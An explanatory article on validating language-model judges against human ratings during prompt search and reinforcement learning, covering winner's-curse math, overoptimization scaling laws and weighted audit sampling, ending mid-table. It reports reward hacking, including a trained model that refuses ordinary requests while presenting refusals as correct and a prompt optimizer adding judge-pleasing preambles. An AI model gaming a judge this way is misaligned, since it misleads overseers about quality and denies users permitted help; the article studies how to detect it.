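# Checking a language-model judge against human ratings during an optimization run

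## How a judge steers a search, and why one check at the start is not enough

A language-model judge is a large language model that follows written instructions to score another system's output, pass or fail it, or choose between two outputs. Developers first used such judges to evaluate finished systems, because human raters are slow and expensive. Many now use them in optimization loops, keeping whatever the judge scores highest. A wrong score in the loop affects the next version as well as the current measurement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes the step from evaluating outputs to guiding their optimization as an unvalidated assumption. One way to test this assumption is to have people rate samples of the output while the loop runs and compare their ratings with the judge's.

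### The loop

An optimization run proposes several candidates, runs each to get outputs, has the judge score the outputs, selects the best-scoring candidate, and repeats from there. A candidate is whatever the run is improving: a prompt, a text, a program or a version of a model. The judge usually scores a candidate only through its outputs. If candidate c produces n outputs, its score is the average of the n judge scores. The simplest selection rule replaces the current version whenever the best new candidate scores higher. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calls this rule greedy.

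In prompt search, the candidate is the instruction text that a model receives before each task. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a version used in production on contracts and code. The current prompt is run on a set of training cases. One model diagnoses the failures, a second drafts a small edit, and a third reviews the edit. A controlling agent then applies it and runs the cases again. The edit is kept if the pass rate has not dropped. A judge can also steer the search without giving scores. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), the judge compares the answers that two prompts produce, presented in random order to offset any preference for a position.

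Program search works the same way, with code as the candidate. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) uses a judge to select candidates for tasks that lack a conventional metric, and splits the problem statement into separate requirements to make the verdicts more consistent. Choosing the best of several texts is a single round of the loop, with nothing carried forward. In reinforcement learning, the candidate is the model itself. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case where the reward is the judge's score against a written rubric. Each update makes high-scoring kinds of output more probable, and a penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

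These loops can produce real improvements. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay about document search, reports that reordering results with a judge also raises quality as assessed by humans. Checks are still needed because the judge's score is a poor guide to how much quality has improved and when it stops improving.

### A support assistant

For example, a company might want a better instruction prompt for the chat assistant that answers its customers. It runs a search for 40 rounds and tries 20 candidate prompts in each. The assistant answers 100 user messages with each prompt, and a judge passes or fails every reply. A prompt's score is its pass rate. Before the first round, people rated a sample of replies from the original prompt, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs on 85% of them.

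The run produces 2,000 replies per round and 80,000 in total. At illustrative prices of $0.01 per judge call and $2 per human rating, scoring every reply costs $800 with the judge and would cost $160,000 with people. For $800, people could rate only 400 replies, or 0.5% of the total. Human ratings are therefore too expensive to replace the judge in the loop, but people can rate a sample of replies to check it.

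### Two meanings of "calibration"

In one sense, a judge is calibrated if its scores match the ratings people give the same outputs. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way when it discusses recalibrating a judge. A "calibration check" tests for this match during a run by having people rate a sample of current outputs and comparing their ratings with the judge's.

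Calibration can also mean that a judge's confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. Landesberg (2026) tests judges this way in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* and finds an average calibration error of 0.12 when the judge states a probability, compared with 0.27 when the probability comes from the model's internal token probabilities.

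A judge's confidence can be well calibrated even when its ratings differ systematically from human ratings. Suppose the support judge reports 85% confidence in every verdict and agrees with people on 85% of replies, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If the remaining 15% are all replies that the judge passed and people failed, the judge still overstates the pass rate by 15 points.

That overstatement is the score gap, which is the judge's average score minus the human average on the same outputs and the same scale. Agreement is how closely the two sets of ratings match output by output. An agreement figure means little unless the statistic is named, and the 85% is the share of identical verdicts. For both measures, a human rating is a score or preference that a person gives under written instructions, without seeing the judge's score. Qualified people also disagree with each other at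 times, and their level of agreement is called the human ceiling. Agreement of 85% is close to a ceiling of 88% but well below one of 98%.

### The outputs move away from the validation sample

The 85% was measured on replies from the original prompt. By round 30 the prompt has been revised many times, and its replies may be longer, more structured or more apologetic than anything the raters saw. The judge may score these replies less accurately, and the early ratings cannot show whether it does.

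Kleinkop and colleagues use the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge's loss of agreement as the stream of cases changes. In their setting, the cases change because users and company policies do. In an optimization run, the search itself changes the cases and pushes them towards higher judge scores, which is more worrying than random change.

The problem predates language-model judges. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) discussed it for reward models, which learn from human feedback to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. These models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs that resemble their training data, but an agent visits new states as it trains.

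A model that predicts well on past data can still be wrong about the option it rates highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and well calibrated on historical data. Its top-rated option lies in a region where it predicts badly, and the realized outcome there is zero. Using separate data for fitting and evaluation does not prevent this. The example is stylized, but the paper argues that ordinary linear regression with many variables fails in a similar way where data are sparse.

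### Selection favours candidates that the judge overrates

Picking the top score selects for error as well as quality, even if the kind of output doesn't change. Suppose each candidate's judge score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed across candidates, each with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 20 independent standard normal draws averages about 1.87, so the highest-scoring of 20 candidates has an expected score 1.87 × 1.41 ≈ 2.64 units above average. Because quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, on average 1.32 of those units come from quality and 1.32 from error.

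Statisticians know this as the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Hu and Tang give a general form:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the candidates' scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. For 4 candidates, κ is about 1.03, which in the example above gives a lead of 1.46 units, of which 0.73 is error. Trying more candidates increases quality and overstatement in the same proportion.

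The judge's error averages zero across all 20 candidates, so a check on outputs from the whole batch would find no gap between the judge's scores and human ratings. The gap is in the score of the winner, which is the candidate the run keeps.

Assuming equal spreads is also generous, because it implies a correlation of 0.71 between score and quality. Landesberg had a GPT-5 judge score four answers to each prompt and found a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores over the whole dataset, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from the judge and the reference agreeing about which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. In the normal model, a correlation of 0.27 means that about 93% of the winner's lead is error, though the top-scoring of 20 candidates would still be half a unit better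 than the average candidate.

So in this model quality rises, but by less than the judge's score. That rise is relative to the average candidate, which may be worse than the prompt already in use. When Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, only 4 to 39% of the proposals after the first rewrite improved on the version they would replace. They also analyse a limiting case in which all proposals are equally harmful and only noise separates their scores. If each round uses fresh test items, a greedy loop then makes the prompt steadily worse, even though every change it accepts shows a measured gain.

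Their noise comes from small sets of test items, and larger sets reduce it. In the support run, a pass rate of 80% measured on 100 messages has a standard error of 4 points. If 20 equally good prompts were each scored on their own draw of 100 messages, the winner would score about 7.5 points above its true rate. If a judge habitually misreads some kind of reply, using 10,000 messages would measure that error more precisely but not reduce it.

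Overoptimization is the stage of a run at which the judge's score still rises while quality as people rate it stalls or falls. If quality is compared with that of the average candidate, normally distributed errors that are independent of quality do not cause overoptimization. Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, can cause it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, ever harder selection brings expected quality back to its starting average. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that led to the paper, describes how mild selection raises quality at first, but the highest scores then come increasingly from extreme errors and the gain disappears. Expected quality does not fall below its starting average as long as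 the error is independent of quality.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed, and a bounded score rules out the heavy-tailed case. The support run is scored by pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%, so rare extreme scores pose little risk to it.

Systematic errors, which are tied to some feature of the reply, are a greater risk to the search than random ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* models the judge's score as true quality plus a bias term plus noise, where the bias covers things such as length, flattery and claims in the answer that it is correct. It defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias term during training. The search selects for bias as well as quality because both raise the score.

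An invented example shows how a small change to the replies can mislead the judge. Suppose people would pass 70 of the original prompt's 100 replies and the judge passes 73. They agree on 85% of the replies, with both passing 64 and both failing 21. The judge wrongly passes 9 of the others and wrongly fails 6. Prompt A fixes five of the replies that both had failed. Prompt B fixes none, but it ends every reply with a confident statement that the issue is now resolved, and the judge now passes eight of the 21 failures.

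| | People pass | Judge passes | Identical verdicts | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 70 | 73 | 85% | 3 points |
| Prompt A | 75 | 78 | 85% | 3 points |
| Prompt B | 70 | 81 | 77% | 11 points |

The run keeps prompt B, and the next 20 candidates inherit the confident ending.

Cases like this break the independence assumption behind the theorems. Commenters on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* raised the same objection, arguing that a measure that tracks quality in ordinary circumstances may have no relation to it elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence does not seem to hold in practice. The discussion also includes a case where normally distributed errors can do damage. If the error is large for middling candidates and zero for excellent ones, the top scores go to overrated middling candidates, however hard one selects.

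### The judge can change during the run

A provider may replace a model without changing its name, or a developer may edit the judge's instructions after noticing a mistake. Scores from before and after the change are then no longer comparable, and the pass rate may jump even if the candidates haven't improved. An edit that fixes known mistakes can also introduce new ones on cases the judge used to get right.

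Wahi reports an extreme case from a loop that rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its ratings of code closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier scores had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the empty rubric as its best version.

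Most of this is avoidable. Landesberg used a dated snapshot of the judge model. *JET* (2026), which searches for better agent programs, fits its judge to labelled runs and then freezes the judge's code and parameters before the search moves to new tasks. When a change is possible or deliberate, a fixed comparison set helps. People and the judge rate the same stored outputs at every check, so a shift in the judge or the raters can be distinguished from a shift in the candidates. Re-anchoring, which means using new human ratings to correct the judge's scores, prompt or training, is one such deliberate change.

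Freezing the judge does not solve the problems caused by changing outputs or by selection, and it may make matters worse. Leike and colleagues noted that agents learn to exploit frozen reward models because nobody can correct the loopholes they find without new feedback. They proposed collecting feedback throughout training. The judge's own score cannot replace that feedback. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates this with BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method. If the relevant documents are defined as the 20 that BM25 ranks highest, BM25 earns a perfect score. Similarly, if the support judge's pass rate climbs from 73% to 95% by round 30, the prompt may be much better, or its replies may have become much more reassuring. Human ratings of replies from round 30 are needed to tell which happened.

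## Evidence that judges and people come apart during optimization

The most direct way to look for overoptimization is to have people rate outputs from several stages of a search and see whether their ratings keep rising with the judge's score. This is expensive, so most researchers use a stronger model instead, which they call the gold model or gold judge, and treat its scores as the truth. Such an experiment can show that the weaker judge's scores diverge from the stronger judge's, but not that people would agree with the stronger judge.

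### Human ratings of summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and collected human ratings. Their judge was a reward model that had learned from human comparisons to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. They trained the summarizer against this judge by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. A smaller penalty allowed stronger optimization.

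The team trained a series of summarizers against one reward model, with penalties of different sizes, and people compared each summarizer's output with the reference summaries in the dataset. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under stronger optimization, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

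This study compared separate training runs rather than checking one run repeatedly, and its judge was a reward model from 2020, not a prompted language model. But people also rated the summaries, and they found that quality rose and then fell as optimization increased. Moderate optimization clearly helped. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model optimized against a later reward model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

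The same study also tested ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. When people compared two summaries from the imitation-trained models, ROUGE gave a higher score to the one they preferred about 57% of the time. On pairs from the models trained with human feedback, this fell to about 50%, which is chance level. Those models had been optimized for the reward model's score, not ROUGE, so ROUGE became less accurate merely because the summaries had changed. Pairs from a better model may also be harder to tell apart, but the reward models' scores still matched people's preferences on 62% of them.

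Selecting the best of several sampled summaries by ROUGE made human preference peak earlier and at a much lower level than selecting by reward model.

The reward model also undervalued shorter summaries, a systematic error that optimization could exploit. The team collected edits that improved a summary by shortening it. People preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The trained summarizers did learn to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about 5 percentage points.

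### The shape of the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted a formula for this rise and fall. Finding one takes far more ratings than people could affordably supply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead of human ratings. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave it.

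They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. To put both on one scale, they measured how far the optimized model had moved from the initial one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this by averaging, over the optimized model's answers, the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. The distance d is its square root:

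d = √KL

For best-of-n, KL depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here log is the natural logarithm. If R is the gold score, set to zero for the initial model, the two fitted curves are:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly it later declines. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The team proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

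The peak of the best-of-n curve follows from setting its slope to zero. Expanding gives R = αd − βd², with slope α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

d = α/(2β)

where it equals α²/(4β). At twice that distance, d = α/β, the whole gain has gone. The curve is symmetric about its peak, and three quarters of the maximum gain has already arrived at half the peak distance.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

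| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Stopping at 20 answers instead of 147 gives up only 8% of the possible gain. Going on to 60,000 loses a third of it.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Gao and colleagues caution that the curve probably doesn't hold near the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

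The proxy score was harder to model, but at larger distances it rose roughly in proportion to d. It also rose faster than the gold score from early on, so the gap between them was widening well before quality peaked. A run can therefore still be improving while the gap widens, and detecting when improvement has stopped requires the average human rating.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons both delayed or softened the decline in gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the model being optimized mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from the initial model. A penalty on that distance did not raise the gold score available at a given distance. It acted like stopping early, but it did not determine where to stop.

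Gao and colleagues also calculated what retraining the proxy on fresh labels might achieve. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run of total distance d has k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage and the same α and β throughout. Each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k stages together give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is βd log k more than a single stage would give. Each doubling of the number of stages adds βd log 2, so the first few retrainings produce most of the gain. The team did not test this, and they expected the formula to fail for very short stages.

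Two later papers extend the curves, again using models as the reference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a model on preference data without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to win rates judged by GPT-4, and the error was about half that of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

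Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far one can optimize against a proxy trained on M comparisons. In their simplified model, with K as the limit on KL, the possible gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among answers and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit, and collecting more comparisons raises it only slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 lifts it from 3.9σ to 4.5σ. The team then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, using up to 300,000 comparisons, and a square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in gold scores.

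These results don't give a stopping point for the support assistant. Its judge follows written instructions and was not trained on M comparisons, and Gao and colleagues tested only best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Distances aren't comparable between those two methods, because reinforcement learning covers far more distance for the same improvement. The constants would also have to be estimated from human ratings. For best-of-n, two checks are enough to fit them, because R/d = α − βd is a straight line, but a small error in one check can move the estimated peak a lot. With the invented values above, the true peak is at n = 147, and people would measure a gain of 0.75 at d = 1 and 1.00 at d = 2. If the second measurement were 0.90 instead, the estimated peak would be at n = 57, and if it were 1.10, at about n = 760.

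### A stronger judge that also failed

Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop holding if models became able to exploit the judge deliberately, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do. They also noted that their experiment could not reveal any errors shared by the proxy and gold models. A study published in March 2026 encountered both problems.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold judge. It scored answers to general user requests from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave only a score, while the reasoning judges, which had also learned from the gold judge's reasoning, wrote out their reasoning first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three language models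 of 4 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 unseen requests.

Models trained against the non-reasoning judges repeated the older pattern. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's score rose and then fell steeply. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With the reasoning judges, both scores kept rising.

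Agreement before training would not have predicted which judges failed. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance) multiplied by 100.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge beforehand | Scores at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Own judge high, gold judge low |
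| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Own judge high, gold judge low |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Both high |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Both high |
| 8B, reasoning, but not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Own judge high, gold judge low |

The judge with the highest agreement in this table led to reward hacking, and the one with the lowest did not appear to.

The team then read more than 100 outputs from a Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The model consistently refused ordinary requests and surrounded each refusal with text that presented it as the correct response. The gold judge rated these answers highly, even after the team rewrote the judge's instructions several times to target this behavior.

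GPT-4.1, a default judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, also overrated the refusing model. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers with a baseline's, and GPT-4.1 gave the refusing model a score of 89.6% on creative writing. That score put the model, which has 8 billion parameters, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3.

Without that reading, the experiment would have suggested that reasoning judges prevent overoptimization. The gold judge was stronger than the training judges, but they had learned from its reasoning and could easily share its weaknesses. GPT-4.1, which came from a different series of models, also missed the problem. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may well catch this particular trick. The gold score climbed slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply, probably when the model being trained learned the trick. A human check at step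 500 might have found nothing wrong.

The human evidence here is informal. The team looked at outputs from one model and described them, without blind ratings or a comparison with earlier checkpoints. These omissions hardly matter for a failure as obvious as an assistant refusing to write an essay, but they would matter a great deal for a subtler fault, such as an answer that sounds better than it is.

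### Prompt optimizers

A prompt search can exploit a judge even though it changes only the instructions and leaves the model alone. In a production case Wahi describes, an agent reviewed contract clauses and explained its findings, and a judge compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer. The optimizer changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but according to Wahi, the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

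Contract reviewers supplied the human reference labels during their normal work. The evidence is still weaker than the two percentages suggest. Wahi gives no case count and no figure for precision before or after. A rate of 23.1% could be 3 of 13 cases and 80.0% could be 4 of 5, but no suite size in the report can produce both, so the two rates may come from different sets of cases. Each rate also comes from a single run, although rerunning an unchanged suite rarely moved a result by more than one case, and the 57-point rise is much larger than that.

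The starting score of 23.1% may also have been too low. Wahi reports elsewhere in the paper that the judge that scored explanations had failed a correct one because it lacked an expected phrase. If that happened often, part of the rise came from good explanations finally passing. The new score would still not be evidence of improvement, because the explanations gained only vocabulary. Only human ratings of the explanations before and after could show whether the judge ended up overrating them, and by how much.

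In a study of legal questions, the judge and its reference, a second model, diverged much less. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimized the prompts that four language models received before answering Swiss law exam questions. Each prompt search ran for six rounds, guided by either Qwen3-32B or DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Qwen3-32B was more lenient, scoring the original answers 1 to 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Both judges then scored the resulting answers to 2,541 new questions. The table gives the gain over the original prompt in points.

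| Model answering | Tuned to Qwen3-32B, scored by Qwen3-32B | Tuned to Qwen3-32B, scored by DeepSeek-V3 | Tuned to DeepSeek-V3, scored by DeepSeek-V3 | Tuned to DeepSeek-V3, scored by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

Prompts tuned to the strict judge lost about a quarter of their average gain when the lenient judge scored them. Prompts tuned to the lenient judge had a slightly larger average gain under the strict judge than under the lenient one. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this difference to the judges' feedback. The strict judge's feedback led to narrow prohibitions, some tied to individual cases, while the lenient judge's led to general advice on structuring an answer.

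On these figures, the search mostly found changes that both judges reward, which could be real improvements or just preferences the judges share. The team reviewed answers to ten questions and found the new ones more detailed and legally plausible. The new answers were also all longer, which is a common way to raise a judge's score. The team had picked the ten questions with the largest score gains, where a real improvement was most likely to appear. Reviewing ten random questions, without marking which answer was new, would have been a better test for the same effort. The search also ran for only six rounds, and the result may not hold for a longer one.

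### A judge that kept its agreement

The clearest contrary case is *InfoMem* (2026), in which Han, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to read long documents in pieces, keep notes, and answer questions from the notes. A larger model, Kimi-K2.6, was given each question from the CorpusQA and LongMemEval benchmarks, the acceptable answers and the trained model's answer, and marked that answer right or wrong. One undergraduate annotator labelled the same answers in the same way and agreed with the judge on 99.5% of CorpusQA answers and 96.8% of LongMemEval answers.

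The CorpusQA figure pools answers from the untrained model and two trained versions, while the LongMemEval figure comes from a single trained version. Raw agreement is also easy to achieve when most answers are wrong. A rater who marked every answer wrong would have agreed with the judge about 83% of the time on CorpusQA and 90% on LongMemEval.

Even so, the CorpusQA result is strong. The benchmark has 329 questions, so three sets of answers total 987, and 99.5% agreement means the judge and the annotator disagreed on about five. If all five were answers from one trained version, agreement for that version would still be 98.5%. The judge marked 48 answers right before training and 64 after training with the full method. Five disagreements cannot explain a difference of 16, so the model also improved according to the annotator's labels.

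The judge most likely held up because training did not optimize its score. The training reward combined a text match between the model's answer and the known answer with a measure of how much the notes helped predict that answer. The judge was used only after training, to score the benchmarks, so the reward did not depend on any errors it made. The check therefore tests whether a judge stays reliable when the outputs change, but it does not test the effect of selecting outputs that exploit the judge's errors.

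The reference answers must also have helped, though a reference alone does not keep scores in line with human ratings. ROUGE compared outputs with reference summaries, and the judge in Wahi's case compared them with a human explanation. In both tasks many different outputs can be good, so resemblance to one of them is a weak sign of quality. The questions in InfoMem have definite answers, and the judge's instructions were to reject anything that omitted or added meaning, which left it little room for error. A support reply is much more like a summary than one of these answers, so the support team could not expect 99.5% from its own judge.

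The annotator also had the acceptable answers, so the agreement figures measure how reliably the judge compared two answers. An error in the benchmark's own answer would mislead the judge and the annotator equally.

A single annotator also provides no measure of how often humans agree with each other, which is needed to put the judge's agreement rate in context. On LongMemEval, the judge and the annotator agreed on 96.8% of 500 answers. Without a second annotator, there is no way to tell who was wrong on the other 16. The direction of these disagreements matters more than their number. The judge marked 50 answers right, for a score of 10%. If it wrongly passed all 16 disputed answers, the true score would be 6.8%, and nearly a third of the reported successes would be false. If the disagreements were split evenly between wrong passes and wrong fails, the score would be correct.

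A second annotator and a breakdown by direction would settle that with little effort. More annotators could not show whether Kimi-K2.6 would still agree with people if its verdicts were used as the reward. To find out, someone would have to train a model against those verdicts and have people label its answers at several points during training. Of these researchers, only Stiennon and colleagues had people rate outputs at several degrees of optimization, and the judge they tested was a reward model.

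## Choosing which outputs people rate, and collecting ratings that can be trusted

In each round of the support run, 20 prompts produce 2,000 replies, and people might be paid to rate 200 of them for a calibration check. The check can detect only problems that appear in the replies chosen, and whether the ratings are a sound standard for the judge depends on how people rate them.

### What each kind of sample can show

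Having people rate a random sample of 200 of the round's 2,000 replies gives an estimate of how often the judge agrees with them on the replies the search now produces. Only about 10 of those 200 replies come from the winning prompt, which is too few to tell much about how often the judge agrees with people on that prompt's replies.

People have to rate replies from both the leading prompt and its rivals to find out whether the search is selecting prompts because the judge overrates them. If the judge overrates all 20 prompts by 3 points, its ranking is still sound, but if it overrates the leader by 11 points and the rest by 3, the leader may have won because of the judge's errors.

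For this comparison, the leading prompt should answer messages that the search has never used. It won partly through luck with the 100 replies the judge scored. Some were better than the prompt usually produces, and the judge wrongly passed others. Having people rate the same replies would correct only the wrong passes. If the judge and the raters both score replies to new messages, that luck no longer affects the comparison, and any remaining gap between their scores reflects the judge's lasting tendency to overrate this prompt.

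A third option is to look for replies the judge has probably got wrong. A second judge from another model family can score the same replies, or the same judge can score them several times. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) ran four candidate judges three times each on 30 answers from an assistant for chemists at AstraZeneca. Agreement between runs, measured by Fleiss's kappa (which corrects for chance), ranged from 0.76 for GPT-5 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7. The judge tends to make more mistakes on replies where verdicts differ, so these replies are useful for repairing it. However, they cannot reveal mistakes that the judges share. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both overrated a model that refused ordinary requests, and a sample of their disagreements could easily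 have missed the problem.

New ratings of the stored replies in the fixed comparison set help to explain why the score gap on current replies has changed.

| Fixed comparison set | Current replies | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of ratings shifts | Score gap grows | The replies have changed |
| Judge's scores rise, human ratings don't | Score gap grows | The judge has changed |
| Human ratings rise, judge's scores don't | Score gap shrinks | The raters have become more lenient |

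A set that contains only the original prompt's replies could miss a change in how the judge treats newer styles, so the team should add a few newer replies at each check. It should compare each reply's new ratings only with earlier ratings of the same reply. None of the stored replies should go into the judge's prompt or training data. Raters may remember a reply, so where possible it should go to someone who hasn't seen it. The judge can rescore several hundred stored replies for a few dollars, even if people rate only 30.

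### Correcting an uneven sample

Suppose a model uses the leading prompt to answer 1,000 new messages. The main judge and a second judge pass or fail every reply, and they disagree on 100. People would agree with the main judge on 50 of those 100 and on 810 of the other 900, so its true agreement rate is 86%. If people rate only the disagreements, the measured rate will be about 50%. No calculation can correct that figure without information about the other 900 replies, which had no chance of being selected.

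Suppose people rate 40 random replies from the 100 and 90 random replies from the 900, and the results in each sample happen to match those in its full group exactly.

| | Judges disagree | Judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| Replies available | 100 | 900 |
| Replies rated | 40 | 90 |
| Chance of selection | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight | 2.5 | 10 |
| People match the main judge | 20 | 81 |
| Only the main judge passes | 16 | 5 |
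| Only people pass | 4 | 4 |

A plain count gives 101 matches in 130, or 78%, which is still too low because the sample contains too many disagreements. The correction gives each reply a weight w equal to one divided by its chance of selection:

agreement = Σ(w × a) / Σw

Here a is 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they don't. Each rated disagreement stands for 2.5 replies and each of the others for 10, so

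(2.5 × 20 + 10 × 81) / (2.5 × 40 + 10 × 90) = 860/1,000 = 86%

The same weights correct the score gap. The unweighted gap is (21 − 8)/130, or 10 points, and the weighted gap is (2.5 × 12 + 10 × 1)/1,000, or 4 points.

The uneven sample is almost as precise here as a simple random sample of 130. Both give a standard error for agreement of about 3 points, but the simple random sample would include only about 13 disagreements instead of 40. Very small chances of selection would make the result much less precise. If people rated only 9 of the 900, each would represent 100 replies, and a single changed verdict would move the result by 10 points.

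The weights work only if someone sets the chances of selection in advance and draws replies at random within each group. Picking replies because they look interesting makes those chances unknown. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that meets both conditions while deciding item by item whether to ask a person. Every item keeps a minimum chance of selection, and the weighted result doesn't depend on the language model's scores being accurate.

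Estimating the average human label takes the fewest ratings when each reply's chance of selection is proportional to the standard deviation of its label, given what is known beforehand. For a pass-or-fail label with probability p of a pass, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for an even chance and 0.3 for a 90% chance. With the example's match rates of 50% and 90%, a disagreement would therefore have about 1.7 times the chance of any other reply, not four times. Sampling disagreements more heavily than this is worthwhile only because the team also wants to find errors to repair.

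On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, Gao, Hu and colleagues needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, while the next best method needed 1,100. They assume that all items come from one unchanging source, which is reasonable for one prompt's replies at one check but not for replies pooled across rounds, because the search keeps changing the replies.

Uneven sampling also helps with rare outputs that matter a lot. Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, had experts code 677 case notes from a homelessness charity, drawn at random within groups. After weighting, 4.6% of all notes recorded a milestone towards housing. Gemma 3 12B, before any training on expert labels, gave a share 3.6 points lower, about 1%. Such an error barely affects overall agreement. In the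 support run, replies that promise a refund could form their own group, with a higher but known chance of selection.

### A split for the support assistant

For a check of 200 replies, a reasonable split would be:

| Source | Replies |
|---|---|
| Leading prompt, judges agree | 90 |
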